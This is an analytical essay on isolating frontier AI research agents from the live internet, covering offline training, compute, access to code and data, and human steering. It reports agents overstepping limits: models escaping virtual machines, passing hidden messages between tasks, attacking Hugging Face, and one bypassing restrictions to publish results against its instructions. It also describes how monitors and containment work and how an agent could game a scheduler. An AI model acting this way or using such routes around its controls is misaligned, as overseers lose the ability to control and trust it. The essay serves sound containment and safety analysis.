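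For many tasks, such as finding a figure in an old report, a stored web page works as well as a live one. In training, stored pages also let the developer compare scores more fairly, because every attempt uses the same pages. Mistakes do less damage too, since a form that a model submits on a stored page does not reach a government agency.

The limits are probably similar to those of the offline web search that OpenAI offers ChatGPT customers, which also uses indexed and cached pages. OpenAI does not recommend it for work that needs real-time information, a guarantee that a particular page is available, or evidence good enough for an audit. If a page is missing, a customer can upload the document or, if their organisation allows it, switch to live search. A model in training can do neither, so whoever writes the task has to make sure the copy contains everything the task requires.

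Interactive websites are harder to save than text. A stored page from an online shop does not show what happens after a customer pays, and a stored login page cannot log anyone in. Developers can instead build working imitations, and researchers had built test environments such as WebArena this way before OpenAI's announcement. But an imitation has only the functions its developers programmed, and real websites have many quirks they would not think to include.

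Developers also learn less from a stored copy of the web about how carefully a model acts when its actions affect real people, though they can still measure whether it finds the right answer. Anthropic acknowledges this tension between realism and risk and has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh them.

Offline training might even encourage the mistake Claude made in July, when Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was not. A model that has seen only copies of websites in training might more readily assume that a real website is also a copy. Neither company has reported such an effect, but a developer could test for it by comparing models trained with and without access to the live web.

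### Testing, training and everyday use

The companies' restrictions differ by activity, and neither company has extended its cut-off to the work that its own staff do with a model.

| Activity | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | Stored web content, with no live internet | Classifiers monitor higher-risk environments; clusters block outgoing traffic by default |
| Internal evaluations | Stronger containment, including offline environments | No live internet since 9 October |
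| Outside evaluations | Approach under review since August | No internet by default in cybersecurity tests, with exceptions |
| Staff using a model for real work | Alignment tests and close monitoring | Monitoring, plus sandboxes or classifiers for the most autonomous agents |
| Customers using a released model | Outside the new training rules | Outside the evaluation cut-off |

OpenAI's rule covers all reinforcement learning of its frontier models, according to APPSO. Anthropic's October rule covers internal evaluations. Anthropic's clusters block outgoing traffic by default, but a default can have exceptions, so this does not establish that every training run is offline.

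For everyday work by staff, OpenAI relies on alignment tests and monitoring. Since August, it has required monitoring whenever Astra runs with access to tools. Anthropic has expanded its monitoring to most internal use of frontier agents, and an automated system reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. Some of that monitoring happens only after an agent has acted, so it can reveal an unauthorised action but not prevent it.

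The most telling example is Anthropic's October decision to cut live web access only for evaluations, even though its report covers unintended actions in both evaluations and internal use. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports that the change applied only to evaluations. One explanation is that disconnecting agents used internally would have interfered with work the company depends on, whereas disconnecting tests was much less disruptive.

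Safety is another reason to treat the two differently. A laboratory may repeat a cybersecurity test thousands of times without the usual safeguards, and the test rewards a model for persistently looking for ways around obstacles. An agent fixing a bug for an employee is less likely to look for a way out of its environment. OpenAI also points out that its released models have completed safety training that a model in development may not have. This is less reassuring for internal use, because staff sometimes work with versions still in training.

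A research agent's work can fall on both sides of this line. Suppose an OpenAI researcher asks an agent to improve a reinforcement learning method. The agent edits code under the rules for internal use. If it then starts a training run for a frontier model, OpenAI's rule would limit the model being trained to the stored web, but it would not cut the agent off from the live web.

*OpenAI заявляє, що більше не навчатиме свої моделі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that many people at frontier laboratories had considered even this much isolation impractical. A week before OpenAI's announcement, Fortune quoted former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who argued that disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would in effect require research teams to move into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. Adler doubted that the security benefits would justify the burden on a company that did this alone.

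OpenAI's decision shows that a laboratory can remove live web access from one of its most important activities and keep training frontier models. It does not refute Adler, because the company disconnected the models' tasks but left the data centres connected, so its researchers can still start a run and read the results from their desks. The secure remote offices in the draft SL5 standard are a more direct answer to Adler.

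### Safety research moved first

OpenAI could not move all its Astra work into the stricter environments at once. In August, while many jobs were still waiting, it gave priority to safety and alignment work. This work would include tests of whether Astra follows instructions when it has a chance to cheat. Some of the first research to resume under isolation was therefore on how to make AI safe.

This is evidence against the view that research and isolation are incompatible. OpenAI had reason to restart this work quickly because it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead with its largest reinforcement learning run. It could hardly have gathered that evidence in an environment that prevented the research.

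However, OpenAI has not said how much of this was research by Astra and how much was research on it. A person can design an alignment test, run it on an isolated model and analyse the results on an ordinary office computer. The model being studied then needs only the few tools the test requires. An agent that designed the tests itself would need much more, including the company's code and records of earlier experiments.

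### How close these environments come to sealed deployment

Training on the stored web is closer to a sealed deployment than a short test is, because it involves models at least as capable as those already on sale, uses a large share of a laboratory's computing power, and is essential to the laboratory. OpenAI has therefore accepted isolation for valuable work, which its use of sandboxes for tests did not show.

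It is still not a deployment in the sense used here, however much it matters to the company, because nobody uses the model's answers except to score them.

Constantin reports that OpenAI considers full isolation impossible for now, because it needs some outside connections to run and monitor its tests. OpenAI's environments therefore fall just short of network isolation. The model doesn't need the remaining connections for web browsing, but they still have to withstand a model that is good at breaking into computers.

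OpenAI tested how well its isolated environments contain AI agents. It had teams of its strongest models, including an upcoming model called GPT-6 Astra Cyber, try to get online, cross internal security boundaries, and communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them. The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents got out of the virtual machines that confined them, and others passed messages between separate tasks. OpenAI fixed the flaws and added monitoring for hidden communication. It said the agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about.

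These results do not show how likely an escape is in normal training, because OpenAI had asked the agents to look for one, and APPSO notes that most of the tests of hidden communication included hints. A model with an ordinary task has less help and less reason to try. But the agents in July had no instruction to attack Hugging Face, and a laboratory trains its models over so many attempts that even a rare failure could happen fairly often.

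The exercise itself may be closer to a sealed deployment than the training it was meant to protect. Besides measuring the agents, OpenAI used their findings to repair its own infrastructure, and sent fixes to the Linux kernel and several other open-source projects that many other organisations use. The agents were therefore doing real work in an environment designed to be offline, and the models behind them presumably include at least one above the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The exercise falls short of a sealed deployment mainly because outside connections remained, and finding a way through them was part of the agents' job.

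If OpenAI had closed those connections, its first sealed deployment of an above-threshold model would have been for security work, although that work would have helped AI research continue. A test of research ability could likewise become a deployment. In July, OpenAI described a model that had found a better way to train a small language model during an internal evaluation. If a developer uses such a result in its own training, the test has produced useful research. A laboratory could therefore end up with a sealed research agent by using what its models discover in isolated tests, without deciding to deploy one.

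## The need for computing power

The first objection to isolating research agents is that it would deny them the very large numbers of chips they need. They do need that many, but it is unclear whether isolation would deny them the chips or only control over what the chips do, which is another way of lacking computing power.

Network isolation causes neither problem by itself. The computers in a cluster exchange data mainly with each other, and disconnecting the building from the internet leaves the chips and the fast network between them in place. OpenAI's training is close to a full-scale demonstration of this. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that on 1 October the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and that it barred internet access for the training.

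An agent under strict isolation could run in a building full of chips and still be unable to use them for even one extra experiment.

### How much computing power the agents use

OpenAI's published figures on agent use mostly cover the agents' own inference, not the experiments they start. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices outside developers pay to use its models. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and infrastructure staff.

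OpenAI also compares the hours its agents run with the hours its people work. Before June, the agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, or roughly one agent per person running around the clock.

The two spending percentiles set a minimum for the average. If a tenth of the staff use at least $7,000 a day and another four-tenths use at least $600, the average is at least $940, even if everybody else uses nothing. A research organisation of 1,000 people would then use at least $940,000 a day, enough to rent about 13,000 GPUs continuously at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. The real number of GPUs could be higher, since $940 is a minimum, or lower, since a company's prices usually exceed its costs.

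A small pilot facility could not supply that many GPUs, but a frontier data centre could. Experiments need chips too. *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) describes a plan to run the research intern on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. It also quotes Pachocki's view that real breakthroughs could be "worth dedicating entire data centers' worth of computing power to a single problem". This is about the strongest case for a large computing need. But a sealed facility would itself largely be a data centre dedicated to one problem.

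How fast the need grows is a more serious difficulty for a sealed site. OpenAI reported that median agent use in its research department, measured in output tokens, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. That is a doubling about every five weeks. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds a similar recent rate for the dollar value of researchers' use. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that by November top researchers were running up bills of as much as $23,000 a day.

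Monthly doubling can't last, since it would multiply use about 4,000 times in a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. But if the doubling continued for even three more months, a sealed site that opened with eight times the chips its agents needed would be using all of them. A connected laboratory that runs short can rent more chips or take them from other work, while a sealed one has to install new hardware and, under the SL5 draft, check it for tampering first.

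### What these figures say about the pace of research

None of this shows how much faster research is going. An agent that spends all night on a mistaken approach adds as much to the total runtime as one that finds something. Spending can also rise because researchers switch to a more expensive model.

OpenAI tracks a measure somewhat closer to results, the number of experiments per active experimenter. In August 2026 it reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise is correlated with use of Codex, its coding agent, but that its supply of computing power also grew a lot over the period. If the fourfold annual growth reported by Epoch AI continued into 2026, OpenAI had about nine times as much computing power in August 2026 as when tracking began. With that much more computing power, people would probably run more experiments even without agents.

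The count also treats experiments alike. Ten quick trials that fail raise it more than one that settles an important question.

In its November update, OpenAI lists agent use under "inputs" to research, and experiments and changed lines of code under "outputs", along with an index of model capability. Only the index measures whether the models got better, but like Anthropic's index, it can show acceleration only after it has happened. METR (2026) notes that working out how much of the gain came from AI also requires estimating the contributions of human researchers and of computing power used in training. METR adds that reports of AI's contributions to research favour successes, so it is hard to generalise from them.

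OpenAI expects that as agents take over more tasks, the least automatable ones will become the main bottlenecks, and says that computing power may also become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. If so, losing the use of a tenth of its chips because isolation is inconvenient would set a laboratory back more in 2028 than in 2026.

### The week after OpenAI restricted Astra

The closest thing to a natural experiment on this question began on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI started requiring Astra to run in higher-security research environments because of preliminary evidence about its hacking ability. OpenAI reports that the GPU allocation for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% over the following week. The allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

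OpenAI gives only percentages, but they are enough to work out how large Astra's share was. Let *A* be the allocation for Astra-class models before the change and *O* the allocation for all the others. The rise in *O* made up 85% of the fall in *A*, so

0.172*O* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*, which gives *O* ≈ 2.9*A*.

Astra-class models therefore started with about 1/3.9, or roughly a quarter, of the total. The part of the fall that nothing offset was 0.15 × 0.592*A*, or about 0.09*A*, which is a little over 2% of the 3.9*A* total.

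| GPU allocation, as a percentage of the starting total | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25 | 10 |
| Other models | 75 | 87 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

Rounding the offset to "about 85%" makes little difference to the result. The total would have fallen by about 3% with an offset of 80%, and by a bit over 1% with an offset of 90%. The restriction took away most of Astra's chips but very few of those used for OpenAI's research.

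These figures cover one week at one company, and only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. The starting point was also unusual, because tests of new safety and security measures used most of the computing power for Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August. Some of those tests may have been about to finish anyway, and their ending could in principle explain most of the 59.2% fall. OpenAI had also just paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, so part of the rise elsewhere may have been delayed work restarting.

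The result is also only indirect evidence about isolating research agents, because in these workloads Astra was mostly the model that researchers were training and studying, not the agent doing the research. A research agent might need fewer chips for its own inference, but it would need access to the code and the results.

### Substitution or migration

OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers moving some of their work to other models while Astra was restricted, and that this matches what staff reported. If so, isolating a model pushes work towards whichever models have the fewest restrictions. If a laboratory isolated its best research agent, staff might keep using an older one outside isolation and give the isolated agent little work.

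That would support the case against isolation, but it also weakens one reason for resisting it. If a developer can move chips to other work so easily, it can isolate its most dangerous model without leaving expensive hardware idle. The company as a whole then loses little, even if isolation greatly limits that model.

The amount of substitution presumably depends on how good the alternatives are. In August, researchers could still do useful work on models less capable than Astra. If a sealed agent could solve in a day a problem that the best connected agent could not solve at all, researchers would have a strong reason to accept the restrictions.

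Alternatively, most of the fall may have been temporary. Many Astra workloads were on hold until engineers could move them to the new environments. Moving them is largely a one-off job, and the first week after such a rule takes effect is probably the worst.

Later events fit this second reading fairly well. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the restriction. By then, it had adopted stricter isolation and encrypted the saved copies of the model to secure its internal work on Astra and similar models. KSL reports that the company was training frontier models again in October, under a tighter rule than in August. Isolation therefore did not stop the work, though it may have slowed it.

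Migration probably explains more of the first week's fall than a lasting preference for unrestricted models does. Some of the burden will remain after the migration, because every new kind of experiment has to meet the same security requirements. Weekly figures for the following months would help distinguish the two explanations. If the most restricted models returned to about a quarter of the allocation, the fall was mostly due to migration, but if they stayed near a tenth, researchers were avoiding them. The figures would have to cover the whole restricted class, because a laboratory moves its chips to the next model once it has finished with the last.

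### The cost of monitoring

Running a dangerous agent also requires chips for the systems that monitor it. OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers, though this varies substantially between workloads.

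With a fixed number of chips, a 20% monitoring overhead reduces the amount of monitored inference by a sixth, because each unit takes 1.2 units of computing power. The effect on a whole cluster is smaller, since many chips are doing other work, such as updating weights. If monitored inference took up 30% of a cluster, monitoring it would take up another 6% of the cluster.

The computing power for monitoring is mostly needed whether or not a dangerous model is isolated, so it has little bearing on whether to isolate one. A connected agent needs monitoring at least as much, because it can do damage in more places. Isolation does affect where the monitoring runs. Detectors that read a model's internal activity have to be close to its weights, so a sealed site needs room for them inside the boundary.

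### Splitting a cluster that also serves customers

Because the SL5 draft bars the public from the network it covers, a laboratory that follows it can't switch the same chips between serving customers and running sealed research. It has to divide its hardware, which is a disadvantage even if the total number of chips stays the same.

A hypothetical company has 100,000 chips, and its customers need 55,000 of them on average and 70,000 at the busiest hour. If research shares the cluster with customers, it can use the leftover chips, which average 45,000. If the company seals off a research site, it has to leave 70,000 chips outside for the busiest hour, so research gets only 30,000, a third less than it averaged on the shared cluster.

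Researchers can use the 15,000 spare chips outside for models that don't require isolation. OpenAI described the same kind of substitution in August, but here it would be permanent.

The example assumes that chips can move freely between serving customers and research, which is often untrue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own clouds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may not control the chips used for this and so may be unable to switch them to research. A laboratory loses nothing by dividing chips between the two uses if they were already separate.

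How much hardware a split affects depends on what the laboratory uses its chips for. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on computing power for training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference, plus $1 billion for research that it spread over several years in its accounts. By these figures, training and research made up about two-thirds of the spending. The figures are old and predate the heavy use of research agents, but they suggest that a laboratory would need to seal most of its computing power to isolate all its research.

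A laboratory could instead seal only part of its research. At three companies Epoch AI examined (OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax), the final training runs of released models were a small share of spending on computing power for research and development. Much of the rest goes to experiments, many of which are separate jobs that could run at different sites. A large training run is harder to divide, so a sealed site has to be big enough for the largest run its owner wants to protect, even if its average load is small.

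Experiments also use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to find bugs or wait between runs. A sealed site can fill this idle time only with other sealed work. Research agents may reduce it, since they can start the next experiment at any hour if they have permission.

### Who decides what the chips do

Strict isolation would remove an AI system's permission to take more computing power without a specific request from a person. Today's agents already have some of this permission, even when people set the priorities. OpenAI's figures on how many agents its researchers run at once include subagents, which are agents that other agents start. Each new subagent uses more inference capacity, though no person specifically asked for it.

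The loss matters because research involves repeatedly choosing how to use computing power. For example, an agent might have 100 ideas, each of which it can test in a small trial that uses one unit of computing power or a full trial that uses 100. Running every full trial would use 10,000 units. Running all the small trials, then full trials of the five most promising ideas, would use 600. An agent that had to follow a fixed list could not make that selection, so it would either need many more chips or test fewer ideas.

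A developer could recover part of the saving by writing the rule in advance, so that a scheduler automatically promotes the five best results. The agent would then have no direct control over the chips. But the rule would cover only choices that somebody had foreseen, and surprising results are often the reason to change the plan. The agent could also influence the scheduler by making its favourite ideas look good in the small trials.

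Strict isolation might be tolerable for the research intern that OpenAI describes, because the people who already make the main decisions could approve a list of jobs each morning. It would limit an automated AI researcher much more, because choosing the next experiment would be a large part of its work. The argument from computing power is therefore strongest against strictly isolating the most capable research agents, where the obstacle is control over chips rather than the number of chips.

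A developer who isolates an AI agent from the network can still choose how much control over computing power to give it. An agent with free use of a large cluster could train a model that nobody had asked for. A quota makes this harder while still allowing research. If a small experiment takes 1,000 GPU-hours and a frontier training run takes 30 million, an agent with a quota of 10,000 GPU-hours a day could run ten experiments daily but would need more than eight years to train a frontier model. The quota would protect much less against fine-tuning, because an agent with access to a finished model's weights needs far less computing power to change that model than to train a new one.

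## The need for code, tools and outside information

Besides chips, a research agent needs code, tools and information, and another objection to isolation is that it would cut the agent off from these. Most of them belong to the developer and can be kept inside the boundary with the agent. The rest are papers, software packages, public code and other companies' models, which come from outside.

### What a research agent reads and changes

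A small open-source system gives an idea of the minimum an automated researcher needs. *Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) describes agents that ran more than 500 rounds of experiments on four projects over at least 30 days. The agent that runs the experiments can read and write files, run commands and launch training jobs. When a job ends, the system analyses the training log and adds the result to a memory file. Only the agent that proposes ideas has tools for finding papers.

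At a frontier developer, the same kind of work involves much more valuable material:

- training code, which the agent edits
- logs and results of earlier experiments, including failures that nobody published
- datasets, which the agent reads, filters and adds to
- cluster controls, which let the agent start, stop and restart jobs
- model weights, if the experiment modifies an existing model or examines its internal workings

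An agent can hardly train a small model from scratch without the company's code, though it can do so without the weights of the company's best model. OpenAI keeps code in a large shared repository, and *Scaling Git at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the repository's size and the demands on it grew at "a staggering pace" over the past year. The company built a new storage system to handle the amount of development that its coding agents make possible.

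A closed outer boundary does not affect this access, because all of it takes place inside the boundary. A developer that isolates its research agents may therefore put its most sensitive assets inside the same boundary as the models it trusts least, and has to set internal permissions separately.

A laboratory can fairly easily limit what an agent can change. Zhang's agents, for example, cannot overwrite the project brief, which a person writes. A laboratory could also let an agent edit a copy of the training code and have someone review the changes. Restricting what the agent can read hinders research more, because nobody knows in advance which old experiment will be relevant.

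### Access in the six phases of research

The six categories that Epoch AI uses for AI research describe tasks, but each task implies some access.

| Phase | Access inside the company | Material from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Plans, chip budgets, records of past experiments | Rivals' published results |
| Design | Results and unpublished notes | Papers |
| Build | Permission to change code and datasets | Software packages, public code and data |
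| Run | Cluster controls, live logs, saved copies of models | None for experiments; a live link for customer services |
| Analyse | Results, logs, sometimes weights | Models for comparison, records of customer use |
| Communicate | Internal documents and messages | None, unless the work is for publication |

OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents wrote into these phases and found that every category grew between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing. Technical help and run monitoring also rose notably, while high-level planning stayed minimal. Most of the growth OpenAI singles out is therefore in work that depends on internal access. An agent can't diagnose a broken job without seeing the system it runs on, or rescue a failing run without permission to restart it.

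The amount of text is a poor guide to importance, since a decision to cancel a project may take one sentence. The amount also depends on how a company sets up its agents. In Zhang's system, training takes up 90–99% of the time in a typical experiment, and a simple program checks on the training every 15 minutes without calling the model.

Agents in a sealed site can't do some of the work on Epoch AI's list. "Run" includes keeping the service for customers working, which an agent can do only with access to internet-facing servers. "Analyse" includes studying how released models behave in use, which sealed agents could do if staff brought in the records. A company with sealed research agents would still need connected ones to keep its products running, but that would do little harm to its research.

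### What a developer can copy in

Papers are the easiest material to copy, because they are small and most stay useful for years. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) tests agents with the network off and every software package already installed. Eight of its tasks come with a local library that an agent can search. The test excludes the internet because agents could otherwise look up published solutions. Unsolved problems have no published solutions, so the internet is probably less useful to a laboratory's agents working on them than to agents taking a test.

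Stored copies of software packages also work well. Researchers often keep using one version of a package anyway, so that updates don't change their results. But a stored copy misses security fixes, and an agent may discover halfway through a project that it needs a package nobody included. *BixBench3* (2026), a set of computational biology tasks, deals with this by sending all web traffic through a gateway that lets agents download from approved package collections. For anything else, an agent submits an address and a reason, and a language model decides whether to allow the request. This model blocks pages that could reveal the answers to the tasks, but a laboratory could have a similar model look for malicious files or for requests that give away secrets.

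*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) has agents try to improve language models over five rounds and gives them access only to Hugging Face's public collection of models and datasets. This covers much of what such an agent needs. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so allowing access to even one outside site leaves that site exposed to attack.

Neither arrangement counts as network isolation, because both leave a working path to the outside. A sealed site would have to store the package collections inside and keep a list of missing items for the next delivery. This is slower but better for secrecy. An outsider can learn something about the laboratory's work from every search or download, but very little from a bulk copy of a public collection.

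The laboratory can bring in public code and datasets the same way, though a copy of an active project soon goes out of date. Other companies' models are harder to bring in. If a company has published a model's weights, the laboratory can copy them once and run the model indefinitely, but it has to choose the model in advance. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) gives agents a container (a packaged software environment) in which the usual tools for downloading models are installed but useless, because there is no network.

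A laboratory can't copy a rival's closed model into the isolated system. It can still run a comparison test outside and bring in the scores, but its sealed agents can't use the rival's model to grade answers or write training data, and they can't use commercial coding tools that run on the suppliers' servers. A frontier developer can mostly use its own models instead, so a smaller laboratory would lose more.

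### Research in closed containers

Several benchmarks for research agents already run without network access, mainly to prevent cheating and make results comparable. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, agents work on 36 tasks, and each container can run for at most 90 minutes. The software also blocks web searches run on the model provider's servers, since these would bypass the closed container.

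*DeltaML-Bench* (2026) is closer to ordinary AI research. In each of its 48 tasks, an agent gets a paper, its code, the dataset and the published scores. The agent then tries to beat those scores in an isolated container with one H100, a high-end Nvidia GPU. A sealed laboratory would assemble roughly the same materials for a small project.

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Fei, Liu and colleagues gave eight combinations of model and agent software 100 tasks based on published science. They disabled the internet for the 30 tasks that had a measurable target. Across all 800 attempts they identified 45 kinds of failure, which they trace largely to agents failing to check their claims against their findings or to question their approach. The same failures appeared in every combination, including those with the strongest models, and better access to papers would not obviously fix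 them. But the study can't show how much internet access helps, because the offline tasks also differ from the others in subject and type.

Agents with much more access have struggled too. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) let agents search papers, models and the web, with the web search limited to pages from before October 2024. An agent using GPT-5 beat the supplied baselines in only 1 of 15 runs. The researchers then gave it the main idea of the paper it was trying to match, which is about the most useful outside information it could have had. In two tasks it implemented the idea successfully and still scored below the baselines. The researchers conclude that carrying out an idea was a bigger obstacle than finding one.

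That result is about an old model, and carrying out ideas is now much less of a problem. Proprietary agents averaged 1.01 on the six model-building tasks in *Singularity-Bench* (2026), where a score of 1 means matching a system built by people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

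Finding research ideas is still difficult for AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. According to R&D World, they had open access to the web, so a lack of internet access doesn't explain the result.

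Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that method's gain. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still fell short. Outside knowledge probably helped them, but a copy of the paper would have supplied it just as well as a live search.

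These tests are much smaller than frontier research projects. A run in *ResearchGym* uses one GPU for up to 24 hours. OpenRSI, an open research community that is building larger tests, lists a pretraining task that needs 18,432 H100-hours per run, or 768 times the *ResearchGym* maximum in GPU-hours. Even that task trains only small models, with up to about 2.5 billion parameters (individual weights). Benchmark designers also choose problems whose materials fit in a container. Their tests therefore show that agents can do small, well-prepared projects offline, but not how often an agent on a large project would need something missing from the container.

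### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best evidence on the value of fresh outside information comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. In one version, the model and data are fixed, and contestants change the training procedure to reach a set level of accuracy in the fewest steps. They publish their code, so everyone can build on the latest record.

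In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents, one using GPT-5.5 and the other Opus 4.7, made about 10,000 runs over two weeks. Both could read the contest's public repository, including proposals that other people were still submitting. Opus set a record of 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry. But when Prime Intellect required the agents to use only new ideas, neither could improve on the baseline. Prime Intellect concluded that agents "need upstream human records to keep improving".

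This is a good argument against cutting an agent off from other people's ideas, but a weaker one for giving it a live connection, because the agents made poor use of theirs. Neither reliably checked for new proposals once a run had started. The GPT-5.5 agent mostly read local files, and took about 74 hours to move from one technique to a closely related one. Opus found one of its most important techniques only after people had restarted it. A fresh copy of the repository every morning would have been more up to date than the information the agents were using.

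Newer models do better, but people are still ahead. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models. The best model, Fable 5, took 2,726 steps, while the human record is about 2,600 steps, according to the published figures. Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting point and that record.

### A discovery that left OpenAI

OpenAI also used the speedrun as an internal test of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model found a significantly better learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of weight adjustments changes during training.

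OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The contest's instructions tell contestants to submit results to its public repository. The model followed the contest's instructions instead, and got past restrictions meant to block outside access to do so. Earlier models had given up when they reached those restrictions.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive records, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. One was the Opus 4.7 entry from Prime Intellect's test, so a discovery by OpenAI's unreleased model helped a rival company's model set a record within weeks.

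After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. In another incident, the model had tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session rather than judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

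OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited internal access, continued monitoring the model, and gave users better tools to inspect what it was doing. On 20 July OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since, and the next day it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

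The model needed the contest's code and rules, which a developer could have copied in, and a way to report to staff. It did not need to publish anything to make its discovery. At a site with no outside connection, it could have done the same research, and the result would have stayed inside. A limit on outgoing data would not have been enough, because the message was tiny.

However, a copy of the contest's files would have included the conflicting instruction. An agent may act on what it reads in outside material, and network isolation only limits where the consequences can spread. Inside a sealed site, an agent that followed a document's instructions over its user's could still change code or data it was supposed to leave alone.

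### Live access or regular deliveries

On this evidence, research agents need recent copies of outside material and a controlled way to get more, but seldom a live connection. If staff bring in new material once a day, it is on average about 12 hours old when it arrives, plus screening time. This delay matters little when an experiment runs for days. A missing package could hold up one experiment until the next delivery, but an agent with other experiments queued can run those in the meantime.

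The change would still disrupt a connected laboratory at first, as OpenAI's restrictions did in July. The laboratory could avoid some of the disruption by recording for a few months what its agents download and building its stored collections before it closes the connection.

Exchanging code with the developer's own engineers may be harder to manage than bringing in outside papers. If a company seals its research agents but leaves most of its staff outside, both groups will be changing the same code, so updates will have to cross the boundary in both directions, perhaps every day. Incoming papers are mostly public, but outgoing code may contain the agents' discoveries, and someone has to review it before it runs on connected machines. The review work grows as agents write code faster. A company could avoid it by giving the sealed site its own codebase, though it would then have to do some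 work twice, or by moving the whole research organisation inside.

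## The need for human collaboration

A company's research agents would keep all their human colleagues if the whole research organisation moved inside the boundary, and none under strict isolation. Most plans for sealed facilities fall in between, allowing a limited number of approved staff, so it matters what a research agent needs people for and how often.

People have three kinds of contact with a research agent. They steer its work by setting tasks, correcting mistakes and deciding what to try next. They read and use its results. And they supervise it for safety, looking for signs that it is doing something nobody authorised. One conversation can include all three, but the reasons for them differ. Better agents should need less steering, because steering makes up for what they can't yet do, but they may need more supervision, because supervision protects people from them. Somebody has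 to read or apply the research for it to be useful, but that can wait until the agent has finished.

### How often people step in

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its coding agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention.

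That figure could understate or overstate how much agents need human help. It leaves out failures, some of which a timely correction might have prevented. But researchers may also interrupt an agent that would have finished anyway, because they are impatient or have changed their minds. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks. Planning also makes up a minimal share of the agents' output, which is consistent with people supplying most of the direction.

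Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that some components of AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved". By Decrypt's account, 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, which could mean anything from writing most of the change to correcting a single line. Writing code by hand is probably the smaller part of this involvement. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that the vast majority of people he met at frontier laboratories now coded entirely through AI systems, and increasingly had AI write the tests and check the code too.

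According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that people were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. This sounds very different, but both figures could be true of the same laboratory. If every code change involved 30 directional decisions, and a person made exactly one of them in 88% of changes and none in the rest, people would make about 3% of the decisions while contributing to most changes. If those are the decisions that matter most, the agents still need people. Anthropic also limited its claim to incremental work between major shifts in the field.

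The Decoder also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly loose prompt. (Post-training is the training done after pretraining, including reinforcement learning.) This is decent evidence that an agent needs little human guidance when the procedure is well known and the result is easy to score. But outsiders can't tell how much help Sol had. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note that the model's 81-page system card doesn't mention the episode.

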